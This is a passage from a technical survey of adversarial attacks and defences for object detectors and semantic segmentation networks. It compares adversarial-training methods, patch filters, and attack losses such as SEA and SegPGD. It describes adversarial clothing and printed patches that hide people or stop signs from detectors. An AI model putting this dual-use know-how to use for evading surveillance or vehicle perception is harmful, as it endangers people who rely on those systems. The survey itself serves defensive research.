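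1. Give each labelled object a patch with a probability of one half, so that the detector also stays accurate on objects without patches.
2. Draw the patch's centre at random from a bell curve around the centre of the object's box. Set the side of the patch to about 0.28 times the box's diagonal.
3. Divide the patch into 64 sub-patches and calculate the average size of the loss gradient in each. Keep the 32 with the largest averages and discard the others.
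4. Add the faint global change.
5. Update the weights and both changes together by "free" adversarial training, with eight repeats per batch.

A box of 120 by 160 pixels has a diagonal of 200 pixels and a patch about 57 pixels wide. After step 3, the strong change covers about 1,600 pixels, or a twelfth of the box.

The random placement in step 2 prevents the detector from learning a shortcut. Attacks usually put the patch at a fixed point relative to the box, such as its centre, and scale it with the box. If training did the same, the detector could work out the box's centre from the patch's centre and the box's diagonal from the patch's width. The training loss would then fall without the detector getting better at finding people. PBCAT removes the clue about position. Its patches still scale with the diagonal, so some information about size remains, though half the objects carry no patch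 and the discarded pieces obscure the square's outline.

Choosing sub-patches by gradient also saves much computation. Earlier patch-based training for image classifiers searched for damaging positions by trial and error. Rao, Stutz and Schiele's method, for example, tries t positions in each of k attack steps. For a picture with n objects, it would need n × k × (1 + t) passes through the network, or 250 with five objects, ten steps and four positions. PBCAT needs one pass, because the gradient that updates the perturbation also identifies the sensitive areas. Training Faster R-CNN with PBCAT took 44 hours on eight GPUs, compared with 34 hours for the pixel-bounded method. Most of the difference came from selecting the sub-patches on the CPU.

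### Results on person detection

PBCAT trains on all 80 COCO classes, but its main tests use adaptive attacks on person detection. The printed-patch attack, which Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé introduced in 2019, uses photographs from the Inria person dataset. The clothing attacks use computer-generated people in front of real backgrounds.

| AP50 for persons, Faster R-CNN (*PBCAT*) | Clean, photographs | Printed patch | Clean, synthetic | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
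|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.2 | 37.3 | 86.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Pixel-bounded, MTD | 92.3 | 54.6 | 89.4 | 1.4 | 34.5 |
| Pixel-bounded, robust backbone | 95.9 | 56.1 | 92.5 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 92.5 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

Against AdvTexture, PBCAT scores almost twice as high as the best pixel-bounded training, although it never trains on clothing. It loses only 0.8 points on clean photographs and does better than the undefended detector on clean synthetic scenes. These clean scores probably understate how much accuracy general detection would lose, because the pixel-bounded training loses just 0.3 points on the same photographs, far less than on COCO's 80 classes.

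PBCAT also improved results on COCO. Under a patch attack that covered 1% to 5% of each object's box, it scored 37.8 across all classes, compared with 30.7 for pixel-bounded training and 18.4 for ordinary training.

The results vary more on other detectors. FCOS with PBCAT scored 58.0 against the printed patch and 55.1 against AdvTexture, but only 26.0 against AdvCaT. DN-DETR scored 56.8 against AdvCaT but only 16.8 against AdvTexture. An attacker who could choose among the three attacks would therefore do much more damage to either detector than to Faster R-CNN.

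The need to look natural also limits AdvCaT. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) dropped the camouflage requirement and optimised every point of the garment freely. Against these clothes, a Faster R-CNN with pixel-bounded adversarial training scored 5.97, compared with 39.6 for such a detector against AdvCaT. The study did not test PBCAT, whose 56.4 against camouflage is probably a poor guide to its performance against unrestricted clothing.

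*PBCAT* defends its reliance on digital tests by arguing that printed attacks are usually weaker because of colour errors and changes in lighting. The 2019 T-shirt results support this. Direct physical evidence is limited to four videos of people wearing the two kinds of clothing, indoors and outdoors. The PBCAT detector found the wearer in most frames and the undefended one often failed, but *PBCAT* gives no percentages.

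### Which parts do the work

| Changes in the training images (*PBCAT*) | Printed patch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square patches only | 35.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Faint global change only | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| Square patches and global change | 72.8 | 24.9 | 19.5 |
| Randomly chosen sub-patches and global change | 59.0 | 14.2 | 47.0 |
| Sub-patches with the largest gradients and global change | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

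Training on square patches alone left the detector almost defenceless against patterned clothing. It did not even help against printed patches, where the undefended detector scored 37.3. Adding a faint change to the whole image during training improved the detector greatly. But compared with training on the whole-image change alone, including square patches helped only against printed patches and weakened the detector against both kinds of clothing.

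Selecting sub-patches by gradient turned this loss into a gain. (The full method's score against AdvTexture is 60.2 in the main comparison and 63.3 in the ablations, a discrepancy too small to affect the ranking.) Randomly selected sub-patches scored only 14.2 against AdvTexture, which suggests that training on more varied, less square shapes does not explain the gain by itself. The pieces apparently have to lie where the detector is most sensitive.

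Training with a larger patch made the detector less robust, even against clothing that covers most of the body. In a version with 16 sub-patches, doubling the patch's side length lowered the score against AdvTexture from 50.8 to 24.6 and against the printed patch from 78.3 to 63.4. *PBCAT* suggests that a large, strong patch can destroy the information that identifies the object, or that the network lacks the capacity to handle it. A faint global change covers the same area but leaves the object recognisable.

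Other settings matter just as much. Keeping 70% of the sub-patches instead of half lowered the AdvTexture score to 19.0, and treating each pixel as its own sub-patch lowered it to 20.4. These comparisons used the same attacks as the main results, so the chosen settings may suit those attacks better than others.

### Repeated rounds of patches and hardening

PBCAT adjusts its perturbation at every weight update. A simpler approach is to optimise a few patches in advance, paste them into the training pictures and retrain the detector. An attacker can then optimise a new patch against the retrained detector, and the developer can retrain it again. In *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026) studied up to five rounds of this hardening on YOLOv10. The *PBCAT* paper had left out the YOLO family because no adversarially pre-trained backbones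 were available for it.

During retraining, each person had a 25% chance of receiving a patch at a random position in their bounding box. Bayer and colleagues warn that patching a much higher share of people would make the detector treat the patch as part of a person and produce more false detections. They compared adding one new patch per round with adding three, and training on only the newest patches with training on all patches so far.

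Hardening achieved little when each round used one new patch and no older ones. The test patches still lowered AP, on the stricter scale from 0 to 1, by an average of 0.10 from the 0.52 that the detectors scored with plain grey patches. Three patches per round worked better, but detectors became weaker against the previous round's patches once training no longer included them. Keeping all the old patches solved this, but newly optimised patches still worked, and robustness returned only partly. Accuracy on clean images barely changed, staying between 0.58 and 0.59 AP when training used only the newest single patch.

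Bayer and colleagues conclude that adversarial training alone is not enough against such patches, but their evidence only shows this for training on a handful of finished patches. These give the detector few examples to learn from, whereas a true inner attack responds to the changing weights throughout training. Optimising each patch took about three and a half hours, which limited the number they could test. They also caution that they used different datasets and ranges of patch sizes to optimise the patches than to train the detectors.

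### Training on the wrong object or the wrong kind of patch

A developer must also choose which objects carry patches during training. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AdROD*, trained a small YOLO detector on stop signs with patches, then tested it on stop signs and other objects. The table gives the share of pictures in which the attack succeeded. Each range covers two to four kinds of patch.

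| Attack success (Wu and colleagues) | Undefended | Trained on stop-sign patches | AdROD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop signs | 38–85% | 9–19% | 15–22% |
| Traffic lights | 44–73% | 23–48% | 10–20% |
| Cars | 87–91% | 50–61% | 25–29% |
| Persons | 59–69% | 65–68% | 9–17% |

The training worked well on stop signs, helped partly on cars and traffic lights, and did nothing useful for persons. On clean images, mAP50 (AP50 averaged over the classes) fell from 56.2 to 53.9. Even the stop-sign result may be too favourable, because the attackers optimised these patches against the undefended detector, not the hardened one.

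The kind of patch also matters. Wu and colleagues covered stop signs with semi-transparent patterns instead of solid patches. At opacities up to 0.3, the detector trained on solid stop-sign patches did worse than AdROD, even though it had trained on stop signs. A detector trained on patched persons did worse still. At higher opacities, the images were so distorted that every detector's performance dropped.

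The same pattern appeared in a test on a private road, where a camera on a vehicle approached a stop sign with a printed patch. The undefended detector missed the sign in every frame between eight and four metres away. Training on stop signs worked about as well as AdROD, against which the average attack success rate was between 2.5% and 5.8%. Training on persons gave much weaker protection.

AdROD trains only on clean pictures and counters unknown attacks by varying the detector at run time. For each frame, a small network turns random numbers into ten slightly different detectors, each of which scrambles the input in its own way, and the system combines their results. When attackers optimised stop-sign patches with access to this network but not to the random numbers, their success rate rose from 19.5% to at most 25.7%. Running all ten detectors takes about 13 times as long as running one,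 whereas adversarial training adds no running time. A second version of AdROD switches on the ten detectors only after a tracked object suddenly disappears.

### Aerial pictures with little training data

Adversarial training needs plenty of data, but a developer may have only a few hundred labelled pictures from a particular camera. In *ARMOR*, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) studied attacks that put a printed patch on a car's roof, which a street camera views from above. They had 780 training pictures and 63 test pictures. They tried adversarial fine-tuning, found it highly unstable and left out its poor results.

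ARMOR trains with random patches instead of optimised ones. It places a square of random pixels in the middle of each car's box and generates new pixels for every pass over the data. It also blacks out everything outside the boxes to make the detector rely on the cars instead of their surroundings. But this creates an even more obvious shortcut than a fixed patch, since the detector can draw a box around whatever is not black. ARMOR therefore trains first on ordinary pictures, then on masked ones, and finally on a mixture of both.

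Wang and colleagues mainly measured the detector's average confidence in the cars actually present. The usual confidence threshold for reporting an object is 0.50. Their average confidence scores are not comparable with AP50.

| Average confidence (Wang and colleagues) | Clean | Patch made for the original model | Patch made against the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
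| With random patches | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| With random patches and masking, before the mixed phase | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Full ARMOR | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

Random patches helped a little against a patch made specifically for the defended detector, but masking accounted for most of the gain. Without the mixed phase, false detections became so common that average precision on clean pictures fell from 1.00 to 0.64, and including that phase restored it.

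Results were similar with printed patches on real cars, where ARMOR kept an average confidence of 0.75, compared with 0.38 after ordinary fine-tuning. ARMOR protects less reliably against an informed attacker. When Wang and colleagues varied the attack, the strongest version reduced ARMOR's confidence to 0.48, just below the usual threshold. ARMOR also did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on clean pictures of moving toy cars, with 0.65 against 0.95, perhaps because motion blur altered the features it had learned to rely on.

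### Defences that filter out the patch

Most other defences leave the detector's weights unchanged and try to remove the patch or suppress its effects. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, compared eleven patch defences in a benchmark with 13 attacks and 11 detectors. Nine of the defences were empirical, and two had mathematical guarantees under strict assumptions about the patches. NutNet and PAD were among the best against patches made for the undefended detectors. NutNet, which uses a generative model to pick out regions unlike normal images, raised the average AP50 for persons from 30.7 to 76.5. PAD, which locates and masks patches using a large segmentation model, reached 76.1 but took around 30 seconds per image.

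Adaptive attacks easily bypassed SAC, which trains a network to mark the patch's pixels. They also easily bypassed LGS, which smooths areas with abrupt changes in brightness, because the attacker could make the patch smoother. PAD and DIFFender, which uses a diffusion model, held up relatively well. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to PAD's complexity and DIFFender's randomness, which make it hard to obtain useful gradients, so the defenses' apparent robustness may be gradient masking. Jedi and Zmask look for high disorder in the image or excessive activity inside the network. The case for their robustness is stronger because a patch that avoids these signs also tends to lose its effect.

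In *PBCAT*'s tests, Jedi's advantage did not extend to clothing. Under adaptive attacks on Faster R-CNN, it scored 64.4 against the printed patch, compared with 56.1 for pixel-bounded adversarial training, but only 2.3 against AdvTexture and 0.7 against AdvCaT. None of the ten filtering and detection defences tested scored above 6.0 against either kind of clothing. SAC scored 57.1 against the printed patch, which is hard to reconcile with the benchmark's conclusion that it is easy to bypass. These scores evidently depend heavily on how well the evaluator designs the adaptive attack.

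Defences that learn what patches look like also depend on their training examples. SAC scored 4.2 against one kind of patch in the benchmark. After Zheng and colleagues retrained it on their larger collection, which did not include that kind, it scored 71.3. Ad-YOLO, which teaches the detector to recognise patches as a separate class, improved only from 8.2 to 37.5 against another unseen kind.

A larger patch can also defeat a defence. Zhang and colleagues tested FNC, which limits unusually strong activity in a detector's features. Against a standard patch, the detector scored at least 53.0 AP with FNC and 37.3 without it. When they made the patch one and a half times as wide and optimised it against the defence, the advantage disappeared. They then made one shirt and pair of trousers to fool several defended detectors at once. When two people wore the set and turned in front of a camera,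 it hid them from the undefended Faster R-CNN in 96% of frames and from each of nine defended versions, including one with pixel-bounded adversarial training, in more than 64%.

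## Semantic segmentation: how stronger attacks overturned early claims

A semantic segmentation network assigns a class, such as road, person or sky, to every pixel of an image. Most research on attacking these networks allows faint changes to the whole image, usually up to 8/255. To ruin the output, a single perturbation has to change the predictions for many pixels at once. A crop of 473 × 473, a common size in these experiments, contains about 224,000 pixels, and a street scene of 1,024 × 512 contains over 500,000. Strong attacks proved hard to build, and early defences looked robust because their developers tested them with weak ones. Coarse attack steps had similarly made the object detector RobustDet look more robust than it was.

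Researchers report two scores. Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels with the correct class. Mean intersection over union (mIoU) is an average over the classes. The score for each class is the number of pixels that the network correctly assigns to it, divided by the number that either the network or the true labelling assigns to it.

The two scores can differ widely on PASCAL VOC, which for this task adds a background class to its 20 object classes. Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024) report in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation* that background covers 74% of the validation pixels. A network that labelled everything as background would have 74% pixel accuracy but an mIoU of only 3.5%, since it would score zero on the other 20 classes. The other main dataset, Cityscapes, has 2,975 training images and 500 validation images of street scenes, labelled with 19 classes.

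### Why cross-entropy makes a weak attack

The simplest way to attack a segmentation network is to run PGD to maximize the sum of the cross-entropy losses of all pixels. A pixel's loss is −ln p_y, where p_y is the probability that the network assigns to the true class y, so it has no upper limit. Once a pixel is misclassified, raising its loss further doesn't help the attacker, but it still increases the sum.

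Pixels that are already wrong also have the most influence on the attack, as Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, showed. They looked at the gradient of a pixel's loss with respect to the network's raw class scores. With K classes, the squared length of this gradient has the bounds

K/(K − 1) · (1 − p_y)² ≤ ‖∇L‖² ≤ (1 − p_y)² + (1 − p_y)

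Both bounds rise as p_y falls. PASCAL VOC has K = 21, so K/(K − 1) is 1.05. If the true-class probability of a pixel is 0.9, the network labels it correctly, and the squared length lies between 0.0105 and 0.11, which puts the length between 0.10 and 0.33. If the probability is 0.01, the network certainly mislabels the pixel, and the squared length lies between 1.03 and 1.97, which puts the length between 1.01 and 1.40.

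The wrong pixel's gradient is thus at least three times as long, and usually more. If both pixels have the same relative probabilities for the wrong classes, the ratio is 0.99 to 0.1, or 9.9. When the class scores are equally sensitive to changes in the image, one pixel that the attack has already flipped can outweigh nine that it has not flipped.

Raising the loss on pixels that are already misclassified wastes much of a segmentation attack. Image classification doesn't have this problem, because the attack has succeeded as soon as the single label changes. *SegPGD* (Gu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) tracked the loss during attacks on an adversarially trained network and found that misclassified pixels accounted for most of it.

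### Shifting the attack to the remaining pixels

SegPGD, the attack that Gu and colleagues proposed, weights the two groups of pixels differently and changes the weights as the attack proceeds. At step t of T, it uses

L = (1 − λ) · (loss of the correct pixels) + λ · (loss of the wrong pixels), with λ = (t − 1)/(2T)

In a 100-step attack, the first step gives weight only to pixels the model classifies correctly. By step 51, correct pixels have a weight of 0.75 and wrong pixels 0.25, and by the last step the weights are almost equal. The wrong pixels need some weight because they can become correct again as the perturbation changes. Keeping λ, the weight on wrong pixels, fixed at zero or at the other values tested worked less well. Two curved schedules worked about as well as the linear one.

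Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper (2023) objected in *CosPGD* that SegPGD gives barely wrong and hopelessly wrong pixels the same weight, and that a pixel's weight jumps when its prediction flips between right and wrong. CosPGD multiplies each pixel's loss by the cosine similarity between the predicted probabilities and the true label, written as a vector with 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. This equals p_y, the predicted probability of the true class, divided by the Euclidean length of the probability vector. The weight is at least 0.99 when p_y is 0.9, between 0.01 and 0.05 when p_y is 0.01, and changes smoothly in between. The method also suits tasks without a clear line between right and wrong outputs, such as estimating how far each pixel moves between two video frames.

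Croce and colleagues added two more losses that measure success by pixel accuracy. Masked cross-entropy simply leaves out every pixel that is currently wrong. The other loss is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the predicted probabilities p and the true label e:

D = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(e ‖ m), with m = (p + e)/2

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Unlike cross-entropy, D has an upper limit, and its gradient shrinks to zero as p_y does. This gradient equals the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by (p_y/2) · ln(1 + 1/p_y), a factor of 0.34 for the pixel at 0.9 and 0.023 for the pixel at 0.01. Under the same assumption as before, the correct pixel now has about one and a half times the influence of the wrong one, instead of a tenth. Influence peaks at a probability of around 0.3, where a pixel could easily be classified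 correctly or incorrectly.

Masked cross-entropy amounts to SegPGD with λ fixed at zero, the setting that Gu and colleagues had found inferior. Croce and colleagues nevertheless found it the best of five single attacks on pixel accuracy in 11 of 18 comparisons (six networks at three budgets each), with the largest margins at large budgets. They suggest that a large perturbation pushes misclassified pixels so far from the correct label that they rarely return, so the attack can safely ignore them. With a small budget, many pixels stay close to the boundary between labels, and a smoother loss such as Jensen-Shannon works better. Their masked attack also used a better search procedure than SegPGD, which may explain part of the disagreement.

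The evidence on CosPGD also conflicts. Agnihotri and colleagues report that it beats SegPGD by a significant margin, but Croce and colleagues found SegPGD stronger on pixel accuracy in all 18 comparisons. Croce and colleagues used their own implementations of both attacks and describe CosPGD with a slightly different formula for turning scores into probabilities, so their test may not be conclusive.

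### Attacking mIoU directly

An attack that lowers pixel accuracy concentrates on the class that covers the most pixels, which in PASCAL VOC is the background. Lowering mIoU requires damage to every class, including rare ones. But mIoU pools the pixels of all test images before dividing intersection by union, so there is no separate mIoU for each image that PGD could reduce.

Croce and colleagues therefore attack an upper bound on the mIoU. Suppose the test set contains 100 dog pixels. The network finds 60 of them and mislabels 20 other pixels as dog. Its IoU for dogs is 60/(100 + 20), or 50%, while its accuracy on dog pixels is 60%. False detections can only make the denominator of the IoU larger, so a class's IoU never exceeds its accuracy. The mIoU is therefore at most the average of the class accuracies, and driving that average low enough forces the mIoU down.

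The average of the class accuracies is easy to split into a contribution from each picture, because each correct pixel of class s adds an amount proportional to 1/N_s, where N_s is the number of pixels of that class. The resulting loss is masked cross-entropy with each pixel's term divided by the N_s of its class. If background pixels are 50 times as common as boat pixels, each boat pixel counts 50 times as much as a background pixel. Croce and colleagues took the class sizes from the training pictures to avoid using test-set information. The attack with this class-balanced loss produced the lowest mIoU of the five single attacks in 15 of the 18 comparisons.

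### Starting with a larger budget

The attack's search sometimes got stuck regardless of the loss function. Croce and colleagues found that larger perturbations still reduced accuracy to zero, so the gradients were informative and gradient masking was not the cause. This suggested searching among larger perturbations first.

Their attack divides 300 steps into three phases. For a final budget of 8/255:

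1. Run 90 steps with a budget of 16/255.
2. Clip the result to 12/255 and run another 90 steps from there.
3. Clip the result to 8/255 and run the last 120 steps.

The final image stays within the original limit, but the search begins from a more damaging point. On a robust network, this approach found stronger attacks in almost every case than 300 steps at the original limit or three random restarts of 100 steps each. The steps come from APGD, AutoAttack's version of PGD, which adjusts its step size according to whether the loss is rising. A masked loss can fall merely because more pixels have become wrong, so Croce and colleagues apply the mask only when computing the gradient.

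### How SEA combines the attacks

The Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA) runs this procedure three times on every image, once with each of the masked, class-balanced and Jensen-Shannon losses. For pixel accuracy, the evaluator takes the lowest of the three accuracies for each image and averages these across images.

The worst-case mIoU is much harder to find because the best attack on one image depends on the attacks chosen for all the others. Suppose one attack on an image of a cow makes the network label some pixels as boat. Those false boat pixels lower the IoU for boats if the network still detects real boats in other images, but they make no difference if it misses them all. With three attacks and the 1,449 validation images of PASCAL VOC, there are 3^1449 combinations.

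SEA uses a greedy search to approximate the worst-case mIoU. It first assigns every image the attack that gives the lowest mIoU when used alone. It then goes through the images in random order and switches an image to another attack whenever this lowers the overall mIoU. The search ends when a full round no longer lowers the mIoU, typically after five to ten rounds. The true worst case could be lower, so the reported mIoU may slightly overstate robustness.

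The table shows how much the choice of attack matters. DDC-AT is an early defence, and Croce and colleagues trained the robust network from an adversarially pre-trained backbone.

| Pixel accuracy / mIoU on PASCAL VOC (Croce and colleagues) | DDC-AT, 2/255 | DDC-AT, 8/255 | Robust network, 4/255 | Robust network, 8/255 | Robust network, 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CosPGD | 7.1 / 3.9 | 4.5 / 3.2 | 89.0 / 65.6 | 77.8 / 47.3 | 56.6 / 26.4 |
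| SegPGD | 3.9 / 2.2 | 2.1 / 1.3 | 88.7 / 64.8 | 74.2 / 41.4 | 45.3 / 15.8 |
| Masked | 0.5 / 0.3 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 89.2 / 65.9 | 74.0 / 40.6 | 31.5 / 10.3 |
| Class-balanced | 2.1 / 1.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 90.4 / 67.4 | 77.4 / 38.4 | 36.9 / 6.7 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 1.2 / 0.8 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 88.7 / 64.9 | 73.9 / 41.3 | 38.6 / 15.1 |
| SEA | 0.2 / 0.1 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 88.6 / 64.9 | 71.7 / 34.6 | 28.1 / 5.5 |

At 4/255, the budget used to train the robust network, SEA is barely stronger than the older attacks, but the gap grows with the budget. At 12/255, pixel accuracy is twice as high under CosPGD as under SEA.

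Raising the number of steps from 300 to 500 lowered the scores by only about 0.1 points, so running the same attacks for longer is unlikely to change them much. However, all three attacks use gradients, and SEA has no counterpart to AutoAttack's gradient-free Square Attack. Croce and colleagues warn that SEA could therefore overestimate the robustness of a defence that works by gradient masking.

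### DDC-AT and SegPGD-AT

Xu, Zhao and Jia (2020), in *Dynamic Divide-and-Conquer Adversarial Training for Robust Semantic Segmentation*, presented what they called the first comprehensive study of adversarial training for this task. They wanted robust networks that also stayed accurate on clean pictures, so they made half of every training batch clean and half adversarial. Their simple baseline did only this. Their main method, DDC-AT, which they presented at a conference in 2021, also adds two temporary branches to the network. Each training step works as follows:

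1. Attack the pictures with three steps of 0.01 each, within a budget of 0.03 (about 8/255).
2. Mark each clean pixel whose predicted class changes under the attack as sensitive.
3. Send the clean pixels that a "mask branch" predicts to be sensitive to an auxiliary branch, and the other clean pixels to the main branch. The main branch also handles the adversarial pictures.
4. Update the network on the half-clean batch, and train the mask branch to predict the marks from step 2.

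The idea was that a sensitive clean pixel and its attacked version are too different for one branch to learn at the same time. As training continues, fewer pixels remain sensitive, and the main branch gradually takes over all the pixels. The developer then removes the other two branches, so the finished network runs as fast as an ordinary one.

On PASCAL VOC, a PSPNet (a common segmentation network, here with a ResNet-50 backbone) trained with DDC-AT had a clean mIoU of 76.0, against 76.9 without any defence. It scored 75.6 under a two-step attack and 33.8 under a six-step one, while the undefended network fell to 5.4 under six steps. But two steps of 0.01 add up to only 0.02, short of the perturbation limit of 0.03, and the drop of more than 40 points between two and six steps suggests that more steps might do further damage. However, Xu and colleagues reported that scores changed by no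 more than 2.5 points with 10 or 20 steps.

Gu and colleagues could not confirm this. They attacked the released DDC-AT network with ordinary PGD and measured an mIoU of 28.5 after 10 steps, 19.0 after 20 and 10.5 after 100. They argued that adversarial training needed a stronger inner attack and proposed SegPGD-AT, which uses SegPGD to make the training examples but keeps the half-clean batches.

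With seven attack steps during training, SegPGD-AT scored 19.2 on PASCAL VOC under 100-step PGD, compared with 17.0 for a network trained with seven-step PGD. On Cityscapes the two were almost equal, at 23.1 and 22.8. With three training steps, SegPGD-AT had a larger advantage on Cityscapes, scoring 13.0 to PGD training's 4.0, but DDC-AT, which also uses three steps, scored 13.0 as well. SegPGD-AT's clean mIoU on PASCAL VOC was 74.5, about two points below that of an undefended network.

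### What became of the claims

Robust image classifiers nearly always lose more clean accuracy than these segmentation networks did, which led Halmosi and colleagues to suspect that the networks were not robust at all.

Halmosi and Jelasity (2023), in *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models*, reproduced DDC-AT's published mIoU of 28.7 on Cityscapes under six-step PGD. With 120 steps, the score fell to 14.3. The CIRA+ attack, which raises the usual loss while pushing the backbone's features towards a random direction, reduced it to 0.53. Using the most effective attack for each image gave 0.51, hardly more than the 0.36 of an undefended network.

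SEA confirmed on PASCAL VOC that DDC-AT was not robust, reducing its pixel accuracy to 0.2% at 2/255 and 0.0% at 8/255. Croce and colleagues could not run SEA on SegPGD-AT because the trained networks were not public.

| Tests of the same defence, DDC-AT with PSPNet | Attack | mIoU, PASCAL VOC | mIoU, Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Six small steps | 33.8 | 28.7 |
| Gu and colleagues | 100-step PGD | 10.5 | 13.0 |
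| Halmosi and Jelasity | Best of several, 120 steps | – | 0.5 |
| Croce and colleagues | SEA | 0.0 | – |
| Halmosi and colleagues | Best of ten attacks | 0.0 | 0.0 |

These tests differ in more than their attacks. Xu and colleagues and Gu and colleagues cut each image into overlapping tiles, attacked the tiles separately and averaged the predictions where they overlapped. Halmosi and colleagues point out that this averaging improves the scores. This difference may explain some of the decline in the table, but it can hardly explain a fall to zero.

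Researchers still use DDC-AT as a defended baseline. *SegPAR* (2026) attacks it by changing only a few pixels, guided by the network's predicted labels instead of its gradients. Adversarial training gave considerable protection on the large Cityscapes images but very little on the smaller PASCAL VOC images. This attacker is much weaker than one with access to the network's weights, so the Cityscapes result does not restore the original claim.

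### Half-clean and fully adversarial batches

The 2024 evaluation by Halmosi and colleagues was broader than the earlier ones. It covered 22 adversarially trained networks, including eight they trained with the SegPGD-AT code. They ran ten attacks on every picture with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and kept the most damaging result. Four attacks came from an earlier version of SEA, and two were their own, built on the Adam optimiser. The other four search for the smallest perturbation that achieves a set amount of damage, and the team shrank any perturbation that exceeded the budget. No attack was best against every network, and the combination was often much stronger than any single attack.

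They also trained new versions of the PGD and SegPGD networks on adversarial images only, keeping the rest of the training setup the same. The table shows PSPNet results, with the clean score first and the score under attack second.

| Training batches (Halmosi and colleagues) | VOC, pixel accuracy | VOC, mIoU | Cityscapes, pixel accuracy | Cityscapes, mIoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All clean | 91.9 / 0.0 | 68.9 / 0.0 | 93.1 / 0.0 | 66.3 / 0.0 |
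| Half adversarial, DDC-AT | 91.4 / 0.0 | 67.5 / 0.0 | 92.8 / 0.0 | 63.9 / 0.0 |
| Half adversarial, PGD | 91.2 / 0.5 | 66.7 / 0.1 | 92.5 / 0.0 | 61.9 / 0.0 |
| Half adversarial, SegPGD | 88.2 / 0.2 | 51.6 / 0.0 | 91.8 / 0.0 | 59.7 / 0.0 |
| All adversarial, PGD | 79.3 / 39.3 | 24.3 / 5.4 | 83.8 / 51.5 | 32.7 / 16.4 |
| All adversarial, SegPGD | 79.1 / 46.2 | 23.3 / 5.9 | 83.3 / 69.8 | 31.2 / 20.3 |

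Every network trained on half-clean batches lost practically all its accuracy, and DeepLabv3, a different segmentation design, gave the same result. DDC-AT and SegPGD-AT withstood slightly larger changes than undefended networks, up to about half a brightness level instead of a quarter, but this has no practical value because ordinary image files store only whole levels.

Training on fully adversarial batches gave real robustness on Cityscapes, but clean mIoU fell to about half that of the undefended network. SegPGD was clearly the better inner attack here, with the trained network retaining 69.8% pixel accuracy under attack, compared with 51.5% for PGD. The idea behind SegPGD-AT may therefore have been sound, even though it failed with half-clean batches.

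On PASCAL VOC, the gain is mostly illusory. The best model under attack has 46.2% pixel accuracy, well below the 74% that a network would get under any attack by labelling every pixel as background. Its mIoU of 5.9 is only slightly above that network's 3.5. When Halmosi and colleagues excluded background pixels, the SegPGD version labelled only 38.5% of the rest correctly on clean images and 9.1% under attack.

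Halmosi and Jelasity hypothesize that half-clean batches fail because they produce gradient masking. In their Cityscapes tests, a network trained with PGD on half-clean batches had a higher mIoU under 120-step PGD than one trained on fully adversarial batches (14.7 against 11.3), although it had seen fewer adversarial pictures. Under CIRA+, the half-clean network scored 0.7 and the fully adversarial one 13.8. One would expect this pattern if half-clean training mainly disrupted PGD's search instead of removing the weakness. None of these studies tested proportions of adversarial pictures between half and all, so it is unclear how many clean pictures a batch can contain before robustness disappears.

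A stronger attack loss does not necessarily make a better training loss. Croce and colleagues found no improvement over cross-entropy when they used their new losses in adversarial training. The Jensen-Shannon loss gives almost no weight to confidently wrong pixels, which training most needs to correct. In *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*, Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026) start with the pixels whose labels are least certain and spread the perturbation to more confident ones. They report that training on the resulting examples makes networks more robust.

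Training on fully adversarial batches does not have to cause a heavy loss of clean accuracy. Croce and colleagues also trained their robust PASCAL VOC network only on adversarial images, yet its clean mIoU was 75.9, compared with 77.2 after ordinary training. They used a newer architecture, more attack steps and half the training budget, but they consider starting from a robust backbone the most important change.

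## Semantic segmentation: training from robust pre-trained networks

The backbone of a segmentation network usually starts as an image classifier trained on ImageNet. A second module, the decoder, learns to turn the backbone's features into a class for every pixel. The developers of DDC-AT and SegPGD-AT, the early defences that failed under strong attacks, started from ordinary classifiers. Croce and colleagues started from adversarially trained ones, much as Li and colleagues did for object detectors. Their method, PIR-AT (short for "Pre-trained ImageNet Robust" adversarial training), works as follows:

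1. Take a public classifier that someone has already trained adversarially on ImageNet with a budget of 4/255, and use it as the backbone.
2. Give the decoder random weights.
3. Attack every image in the batch with two or five steps of PGD on the ordinary cross-entropy loss, again within 4/255.
4. Update the whole network to lower the cross-entropy on the attacked images.

The main backbone, a ConvNeXt-T, classifies 72.7% of ImageNet images correctly and 49.5% under attack. The ordinary version classifies 80.9% correctly and 0.0% under attack. The decoder is UPerNet, a common design.

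### Why a good attack loss makes a poor training loss

The losses that make SEA a strong attack did not help Croce and colleagues in training, because these losses give little or no weight to pixels the network confidently mislabels. If the network gives the true class a probability of 0.001, the gradient of the Jensen-Shannon loss is only about 0.35% of the cross-entropy gradient, so the weight update would do little to correct the network's worst mistakes. Masked cross-entropy would be even worse, because it would train only on pixels the network already labels correctly.

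This argument does not rule out using a special loss only for the inner attack and cross-entropy for the weight update, as SegPGD-AT and some newer methods do.

### What the robust start saves

The table shows pixel accuracy and mIoU on PASCAL VOC, with SEA as the attack. The cost column gives the number of passes through the network per training image.

| Backbone at the start | Attack steps | Epochs | Cost | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 |
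|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 50 | 150 | 93.4 / 77.4 | 2.6 / 0.1 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
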